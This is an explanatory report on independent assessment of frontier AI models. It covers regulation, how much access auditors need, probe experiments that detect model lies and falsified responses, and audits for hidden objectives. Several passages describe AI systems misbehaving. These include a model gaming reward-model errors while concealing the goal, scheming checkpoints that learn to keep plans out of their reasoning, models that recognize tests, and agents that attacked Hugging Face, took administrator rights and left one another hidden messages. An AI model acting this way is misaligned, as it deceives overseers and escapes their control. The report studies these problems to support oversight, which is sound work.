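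Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices the American brokerage firms that fund it. Such a body could recruit experts quickly. Whether it met the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would depend on who governed it, and it would fail the first condition if the developers did.

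The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could do more to protect AI companies than people. A company might, for instance, produce a certificate in court after its model had hurt someone. The paper's example of a disappointing scheme is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Rules about payment also can't fix a problem described in the center's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which is that even good assessors struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they intend.

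Another remedy, which needs no legislation, is for the insurer to choose and pay the assessor itself, perhaps sharing the cost with other insurers that use the same model. The assessor would then want to please the people who rely on the report. The developer would still have to grant access for anything beyond black-box testing, and the insurers would have to decide who else may see the findings.

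### Who can require a check today

The most prominent US commitment to independent assessment is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its text leaves open turning the steps into law later.

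The six companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by December 31. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They will check the companies' safety controls, but the companies' minimum internal standards for those controls are not due until January 31, a month after the hiring deadline. An auditor hired that early may help write the standards, and would then be reviewing its own advice.

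Desai points out that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. And because the auditor's task is to assess the company's controls, a favorable report need not cover how a particular model behaves on an insurer's help line.

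A June executive order lets the federal government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers can decline, Newsday (2026) reported.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 and effective at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The first audits are due in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Transparency Coalition reports that the law also sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. The coalition describes no Illinois counterpart to California's register, so developers may have wide discretion over whom they hire. A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and a developer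 can release several models between audits.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission can evaluate such a model itself or appoint outside experts, who must be independent of every AI provider. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to examine every model, and it sets no deadline for doing so.

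The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models calls for independent external evaluators where a model could cause harm on a large scale. It exempts developers that search for qualified evaluators but cannot find any. While assessors remain scarce, that exception could excuse many developers.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a congressional discussion draft on Representative Jay Obernolte's website, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. The draft, dated June 2, still has blanks for its purpose and the responsible committee. It gives the insurer no rights. An American insurer that wants an independent check before 2028 will have to write one into its contract with the developer, with terms for who chooses the assessor, who pays and who receives the full report.

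## How much access, data and computing power a check needs

The insurer and the developer also have to agree on how much of the system the assessor may see. An assessor with too little access can miss the fault the insurer is worried about, but one who demands full access may be refused any. For years the two sides argued about this mostly from principle. In November, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much extra access helps and whether more data or computing power can replace it, in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

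### Why prompts alone may not be enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for deeper access. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an assessor who can only send prompts has to guess which ones matter. Those guesses tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors, where a particular phrase makes the model misbehave. An assessor can use the 2,995 poison requests in the earlier example to estimate how often the model fails on ordinary requests, but not to rule out a strange request that makes it fail every time.

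With black-box access, the assessor cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. A developer who learns the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An assessor with the weights can calculate how a slight change to each part of the input would shift the output, then repeatedly adjust the input to bring the model closer to failing. This works very well on image models. It is harder with text, because a word cannot change slightly, but researchers have found workarounds that can produce gibberish no human tester would think to type. The assessor can also alter the internal activations directly and check whether the model stays safe, which is a harder test than any list of prompts.

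The assessor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether its safety training survives. A small number of harmful examples can undo that training almost completely. This check matters most if the weights might leak or if customers can fine-tune the model themselves.

Internal access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose the insurer worries that the model flatters customers by agreeing with their politics. Testing with prompts can only find examples of flattery. But if the assessor cannot tell from the model's activations whether a customer claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to that claim. The evidence is imperfect, since a better method might find the information.

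Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting a model's internals are still immature and that some black-box attacks on language models, including some written by skilled people, compete well with white-box ones. An assessor without the weights can also develop white-box attacks on open models and try them on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

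*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any assessment. Such access shows how the actual system behaves, works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because black-box access can be necessary but not sufficient.

### Why developers resist

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary" and wants weights and training data protected. It would base access on the task, since an assessor who reruns the developer's tests needs the model and the test documents, while one who applies new methods needs more hands-on time with the model.

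Developers worry partly about trade secrets. Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, explains that almost any information can qualify as a trade secret if the company keeps it secret and the secrecy makes it valuable. Training data may also contain personal information, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its filters. Assessors also have secrets to protect, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out, because a developer who sees the test questions can train the model on them.

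White-box access carries real risks, including leaks, but they don't justify limiting assessors to black-box access. Casper and colleagues note that an assessor can run white-box analyses on the developer's own servers without copying the weights. They add that the developer's employees may be a bigger leak risk than assessors, because rivals regularly try to recruit them. Black-box access has risks too. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which outsiders used ordinary queries to extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

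Casper and colleagues suspect that developers also fear a closer look might reveal poor performance or careless risk management and create legal liability, so it matters who decides what the "minimum necessary" is. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the research institute AVERI, proposes a parity rule, under which outside assessors should get the equivalent of any type of access the developer's own staff used in their tests, unless the developer can show that the assessors don't need it. For tests of deception, the proposed minimum includes the model's raw written reasoning, its internal activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with weaker safety training, partly because models can now often recognize a test. Apollo Research carries out such tests and would benefit from the rule, but the rule puts the burden of proof on the developer,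 which has the information.

### Measuring what each resource buys

Goyal and colleagues jointly varied access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of the assessor's analysis tool, which stands in for computing power. The tool is a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. It takes in whatever the assessor can see and outputs a verdict. For each combination of resources, the researchers trained probes 64 times and scored them on cases held back from training.

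In the first task, the probe estimates a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on artificial data, rewarding large gaps in some and penalizing them in others. Each estimate used between 4 and 100 queries.

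Access to the classifier's internals mattered least here, reducing the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the probe was reasonably large. The gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, so an assessor mainly needs to see enough of them.

Sampling arithmetic supports the same conclusion. With *m* people in each group, the standard error of the estimated gap (the typical size of the sampling error) is at most √(0.5/*m*). That is 0.1 for 50 people in each group, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 5,000 in each. If the insurer wants to know whether the help line passes complaints from two groups of customers to a human equally often, its assessor should ask for more queries before asking for the model's weights.

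The second task tests whether the probe can detect a developer who falsifies responses. The assessor sends a query, but the developer secretly runs a different one and returns that response. To make the switch hard to spot, the researchers chose a substitute that resembled the original query and got the opposite answer with similar confidence. They trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task.

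Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen falsified response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only yes-or-no answers, the probe stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Giving the probe access to the classifier's raw confidence score added 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by another 0.06, and adding the one nearest the input raised it by 0.05, for a total of about 0.69. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details of the query that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and a larger probe rarely helped.

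These scores depend on how carefully the developer cheats. In one variation, the researchers substituted the closest query with the opposite answer. The classifiers were barely confident about those substitutes, so the confidence score alone was enough to detect them almost perfectly. A real developer might cheat more carefully than in the main experiment, for instance by inventing activations to match the original query, which the researchers did not try.

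### Detecting lies in large language models

The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Goyal and colleagues took existing transcripts in which a user asks whether a statement, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", is true. Hidden instructions tell the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the instructions called for deception and the model answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe's input includes the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

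The table shows the AUROC for the largest probe, averaged over the four models.

| What the assessor sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply text | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Also the word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer, close to the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first hidden layer makes the biggest difference, and the deeper ones add little. Making the probe 25 times larger adds at most 0.035.

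The researchers also drew level curves, which join combinations of resources that give the same score. An assessor with access to one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts scores 0.98, and so does one with all six layers and 560 transcripts. A developer could therefore keep five layers private and supply more transcripts instead, without lowering the score. With text alone, 3,000 transcripts score about the same as 800 with word probabilities. But on average, even 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer scored lower (0.90) than 100 with one (0.92). In the falsification task, no such exchange was possible for an assessor with only yes-or-no answers.

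How far access, data and computing power can substitute for one another also varies by model. For Mistral, extra transcripts could make up for the missing hidden layers. With a smaller probe and 3,000 transcripts, reply text alone gave 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so an access rule based on results for Gemma could be too lax for Mistral.

The high scores did not carry over to other kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on transcripts in which models denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, changed their usual answer to a multiple-choice question when the user stated a harmful purpose, or described themselves as the opposite of what they usually claim to be. With the most data and access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Adding transcripts often made these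 results worse, and adding layers sometimes did too, probably because the probe had fit one kind of lie too closely. An assessor who advertises a lie detector with a score of 0.99 should have to specify which kinds of lies it detects.

The classifiers in the first two tasks take only five inputs and have 56 artificial neurons in their hidden layers, so those results may not apply to a frontier model. The language models are realistic, but most of the lies were staged. Each result is a lower bound on what an assessor could achieve with the same resources, because someone might design a better probe. But the level curves plot the best of 64 runs, which is more than a single assessor should expect. An assessor would also need examples of known lies to train a probe, and may not have them for a closed model.

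### Four teams look for a hidden objective

Goyal and colleagues did not test access to the weights or training data in their experiments, but they cite an earlier experiment that did as evidence that such access matters. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue an objective without revealing it. The model had learned about errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and it tailored its answers to those errors to get high scores, even if that made the answers worse. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model.

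Four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, writing prompts to provoke revealing behavior, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into patterns that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and did not find the objective.

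This supports Casper and colleagues, although four teams make a very small sample. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result is little help to a developer willing to share only one. The task was also harder than checking a stated claim, because the teams didn't know what they were looking for. An assessor searching for unknown problems probably needs deeper access than one checking a specific claim.

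### Testing before the final checkpoint

Even an assessor with full access to the final checkpoint may be too late to prevent some harm, because it happens during development. Apollo Research gives the break-in at Hugging Face as an example.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can escape detection if it misbehaves only when it won't get caught and if people cannot follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. It might acquire these traits only late in training. Suppose an early checkpoint writes in its reasoning that it will give the answer the grader rewards in order to protect a goal of its own. The developer notices and adds training examples with nicer reasoning, and the final checkpoint no longer writes this. Tests of the final checkpoint may not show whether the new examples fixed the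 problem or taught the model to keep its plans out of its reasoning.

The simplest remedy is to test intermediate checkpoints. The developer can run the assessor's tests and return the transcripts, or let the assessor query the checkpoints directly. Apollo Research prefers direct access because the assessor can then follow up on anything odd. With more access, the assessor could inspect the training examples and rewards to see whether training ever rewarded scheming. It could also review a log of the problems the developer noticed and what it changed in response. Even if each change is reasonable, a long series of them can amount to training the model to look good.

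Some of the developer's secrets are harder to protect than others. The reasoning that checkpoints produce is valuable to a rival mainly in bulk, so the developer can keep it on its own machines and limit how much leaves them. But a training method may fit into a few sentences, and once an assessor has read them, only a confidentiality agreement protects the developer. Apollo Research suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighboring checkpoints that behave very differently.

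The argument about scheming assumes that scheming is easier to detect partway through training than at the end. Apollo Research thinks this is likely but is very uncertain, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments. It also intends to carry out these assessments itself. Testing checkpoints still seems worth trying, because evaluators can do it during training without delaying the release. The developer has to agree before training starts so that it keeps the checkpoints they need.

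Testing should also continue after release. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests testing again after significant changes to the system, and when outside advances let users get more out of an unchanged model.

### Choosing the least access that settles a claim

An assessor can work out what to ask for separately for each claim.

1. Decide what evidence would show that the claim is false and where it would appear: in the model's answers, in its internals, in the training data or in the records of the training run.
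2. Calculate how many cases the check would take with the least access that could reveal this evidence. For a claim about outputs, extra queries are usually easier to obtain than extra access.
3. Consider how a dishonest developer could pass. If it could send back prepared answers, the assessor needs something harder to fake, such as activations, or a way to confirm which model is answering.
4. Rehearse on open models. The assessor can plant a known fault in a model with downloadable weights and try to find it at each level of access. Because the results of Goyal and colleagues varied so much, it should use several models and include kinds of faults that its tools have not trained on.
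5. Request the lowest level that worked, in its narrowest form. This might be one hidden layer instead of six, or permission to run an analysis on the developer's servers.
6. If the developer refuses, narrow the claim to what the available access can settle, and record the refusal in the report.

For some of the claims discussed so far, this gives the following starting points.

| Claim | Least access likely to settle it | What to examine |
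|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 poison requests get a harmful answer | Black-box access and about 3,300 requests | The service on sale |
| The help line passes on complaints from two groups equally often, to within two percentage points | Black-box access and up to 10,000 queries | The service on sale |
| The model refuses dangerous requests without help from filters | Queries to the model with the filters off | The checkpoint on sale |
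| The model stays safe if a customer fine-tunes it | Permission to fine-tune a copy on the developer's servers | The checkpoint on sale |
| The training data contain no medical records | The full training data, which no access to the model can replace | The dataset used in training |
| Training gave the model no incentive for subversion | Intermediate checkpoints, training examples, rewards and logs | The whole training run |

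## Letting assessors work inside the company

An assessor who needs intermediate checkpoints, training records and internal logs usually has to work on the developer's premises, because few developers will let such material leave. The two sides sign an agreement on what the assessor may see, who they may talk to and what they may publish. Until recently, even these agreements could be secret. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. One excerpt defines the contract's own terms as confidential information.

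In 2026, assessors began to publish their terms. That summer, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face break-in from inside OpenAI. It published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

METR also had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). During that period, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get "employee-like access". The team's six members have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*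 (2026).

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab), and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models).

| Term | METR on the Hugging Face break-in | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's November pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three researchers, six days | About 2.5 full-time posts for eleven weeks; a team of six with employee-like access from October | Apollo: six people, four months. Transluce: six weeks |
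| Subject | Seven agreed questions about events from June 26 to July 13 | How far AI speeds up the company's research | Apollo: subversion. METR: misbehavior in one large training run. Transluce: OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire: model internals |
| Material | About 1,300 agent transcripts; more than 70,000 messages and files | Data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use; a private risk report | Selected models, checkpoints, test results and monitoring records, depending on the assessor |
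| Staff | Nine OpenAI researchers | About fifteen interviews | Apollo: employees on an approved list, others only after involving OpenAI |
| Equipment | OpenAI's premises and models | Anthropic's hardware and workspace | Transluce: OpenAI's devices and workspace, plus some of its own tools |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in free model use | None, but free model use | METR and Transluce accept none |
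| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | Apollo and Transluce: OpenAI can request removal of confidential information |
| Right to describe limits | The scope, the main terms and the redactions | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | Apollo and Transluce: the limits and their effect on the conclusions |

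### Systems, staff and tools

Restricting assessors to a range of dates can weaken their evidence even about events within that range. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had left one another messages in a store of software packages. OpenAI copied the store on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it, so they could have edited or deleted earlier messages. METR thought this unlikely but couldn't check, because those later days were out of scope and it had no transcripts from them.

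Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's 91-page report, and that OpenAI's account also covered the days before and after the attack. METR had not seen that account in advance, and its task did not include confirming it, so METR's report is not an endorsement of OpenAI's.

Access to staff matters because employees can point out problems an outsider would not think to look for. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend on the procedures and norms around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs the model. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says interviews help assessors find their blind spots.

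At OpenAI, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before they can have a substantive conversation. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in August. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the monitoring records. Otherwise, if OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having mistaken remarks published, but it may discourage employees with serious concerns from speaking, because their employer controls the process.

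In the Hugging Face investigation, METR used tools from OpenAI, the company under investigation. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that its analysis agents often adopted the attackers' point of view. One, for example, described an attacker's malicious code submission without making clear that it was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies but was not confident it would have caught them.

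This falls short of the technical independence that software checkers traditionally aim for. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's machines might have avoided the problem, but it would probably have been less capable. Without AI help, METR could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

### Vetting, payment and asking for more

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some screening is reasonable for people who will use unreleased models, but a developer could also use it to keep out a known critic. An agreement should require a reason for each rejection and let the assessor publish the number of rejections.

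METR is funded by donations, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* rules out payment for risk assessments. However, METR accepts free use of developers' models, which it also uses for other research and for engineering. A developer who disliked a report could withdraw that access or not invite METR back. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR acknowledges that its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. METR stands by its conclusions, but the footnote is useful to readers because it describes a pressure that assessors can face even when they take no payment.

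The right to ask for more material greatly improved that investigation. METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI and at first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this selection could miss agents that had helped in less obvious ways, and OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

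METR then checked how complete the new set was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other assessors could use the same method whenever a developer supplies two records of the same events, provided the developer did not filter both the same way.

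Transluce can also ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to agree to modest requests.

### Publication and disputes

Developers can often protect their secrets without removing an assessor's findings from the public report. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the AI agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. Where OpenAI removed details, it and METR tried to agree on a description of what was missing.

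Transluce faces a broader restriction, a rule that could conceal a serious problem. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR could publish its findings about that model under its agreement, but Transluce could not under its pilot terms.

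Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the committee. This is better than letting the team under assessment settle those disputes. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own foundation, so an outside arbitrator would be more convincing to a customer such as the insurer.

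Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. A shared standard helps because a small assessor otherwise has to negotiate every term alone with a much larger company. It also makes reports easier to compare. The forum cannot force a developer to accept the standard, so a report that cites AEF-1 may still describe conditions that fall below it. The insurer should read the description of those conditions before the findings.

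### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most revealing test of these terms so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. Its main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score.

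Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The choice of method affected the estimate at least as much as statistical noise did. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

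METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress doubled, it would have reached about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

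The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in a confidential version was only slightly below two, and the company called a higher factor plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording might pass verification, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would give most readers the wrong impression.

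In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for questioning either statement.

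### What the redactions mean

Anthropic let METR freely state its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The evidence left after redaction is not a random sample of what METR saw. An assessor might have ten findings, six suggesting rapid progress and four suggesting slow progress. If the developer removes the six because they reveal training methods, the remaining four will seem to contradict the assessor's conclusion that progress is rapid. Readers should therefore give more weight to METR's stated conclusion than to their own reading of the visible evidence.

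Readers should also treat the conclusion as an expert opinion that they cannot check. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure about them. Another assessor with the same evidence might have reached a different figure.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this kind of dependence also holds back the science. Cotra took part in METR's Hugging Face investigation but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Cotra notes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardized claims that an assessor could simply confirm or refute. Researchers need to see and dispute the evidence before they can develop such methods.

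OpenAI had the same right to remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report, but METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted. One likely reason for the difference is that evidence about the speed of research reveals more about how a company trains its models. Readers cannot tell from a redaction clause how much is missing, so the assessor needs the right to disclose this.

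Anthropic could redact more in the November report than the reasons for secrecy in its October 15 announcement would justify. Those reasons were that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. 春夏冬 also reports that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. That protects METR's conclusions, but under the November terms Anthropic could still have removed evidence for them, such as an embarrassing email about a skipped safety check, even if it was useless to attackers and competitors.

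METR began the work two months before the announcement, so the broader right may come from an earlier agreement. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, which fits the reasons it gave in October. The public cannot check whether every redaction served that purpose. Future agreements should list the permitted reasons in the redaction clause and require the developer to give one for each redaction.

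### Why OpenAI's limits drew criticism

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its pilot does not offer this. Von Arx complained to NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees.

In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo also objected to the limits, which it considered too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may be unable to support a claim about training as a whole, however good its work on that part is.

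OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the company was already sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but he argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. This work may be valuable, but the insurer shouldn't count it as an independent check unless Goodfire also publishes conclusions about a stated claim.

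Starting with a few models and a short period is reasonable for a pilot. The restrictions on conversations are harder to justify, since OpenAI can already request the removal of confidential information before publication. Their main added benefit to OpenAI is that assessors learn fewer secrets, which matters less if assessors are good at keeping them.

### The assessor as a possible leak

Assessors are attractive targets because they may hold confidential material from several competing developers. METR (2026) described its precautions in February. Only researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. New staff practice deflecting awkward questions. METR also had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers the design of an organization's security controls at one point in time.

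METR (2026) disclosed in August that two incidents followed within a few months. In March, a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a METR key for using public models. The app on the server was written by AI and had a flaw that silently switched off the login. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key, and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. The developer had given METR the credits for free with no spending limit, and METR was used to heavy traffic from its own tests, so it did not notice sooner.

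In May, hackers probed METR's public systems, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer let people access unpublished results. Its database wasn't meant to hold anything sensitive, but some confidential model data had been added by mistake. METR took the viewer offline after a tip about the hackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually reported it.

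METR and its security consultants believe that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. In March, access rules limited the damage because the researcher had no access to confidential models. In May, METR was partly lucky because the attackers tried the vulnerable entry point but did not find the bug. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

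An access agreement should therefore set security requirements for the assessor and a deadline for reporting a breach. It should also require the most sensitive material to stay on the developer's machines. Both incidents began on systems outside the developers' control, so having assessors work inside the company may be safer than sending transcripts to their office.

Confidentiality can also conflict with the right to report refusals. METR warns its staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information. For example, if an assessor reports that a developer refused to share records of a particular training run, competitors learn that the run exists. The two sides should agree on how specifically the assessor may describe a refusal before the work begins, when neither yet knows which refusals will matter.

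## Running checks without revealing the model, the data or the test

Even with security terms in a contract, each side has to trust the other's staff and computers. The developer does not want its weights or training data in an assessor's office, and the assessor does not want the developer to train its next release on the assessor's 3,328 poison requests. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the usual protections for test questions as contracts and promises not to log them. Some newer methods rely less on promises, though each still requires trust in something.

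### Sending the program to the data

In remote execution, the assessor writes a program, and the developer approves it, runs it on its own machines and shares only the agreed result. The nonprofit OpenMined makes PySyft, open-source software for this.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how outside researchers used privacy-enhancing technology in 2023 to study whether the recommendation algorithm of Dailymotion, a French video platform, favored sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion loaded its records onto a secure server and gave the researchers invented records to use while developing their program. The researchers submitted the program with an explanation of what it would measure. Dailymotion approved it, and the researchers learned that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.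 Because they never saw the real records, the project did not need an extensive legal review.

The insurer's assessor could send its screening tool to the training data in the same way and get back a count of suspected medical records. However, the assessor would have developed the tool on mock documents, which might not include scanned handwriting, so the tool could miss handwritten records in the real data. The count also wouldn't show whether the patients are real. The assessor should therefore negotiate in advance for the right to read a small sample of the flagged documents.

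The assessor has to trust the developer, which controls the server and could run the program on a cleaned-up copy of the data. Beers and Toner note that future versions could stop owners from deleting logs or swapping in a different model. They add that in every deployment so far, the owner could refuse any question, and suggest that legislation could require owners to cooperate with important research.

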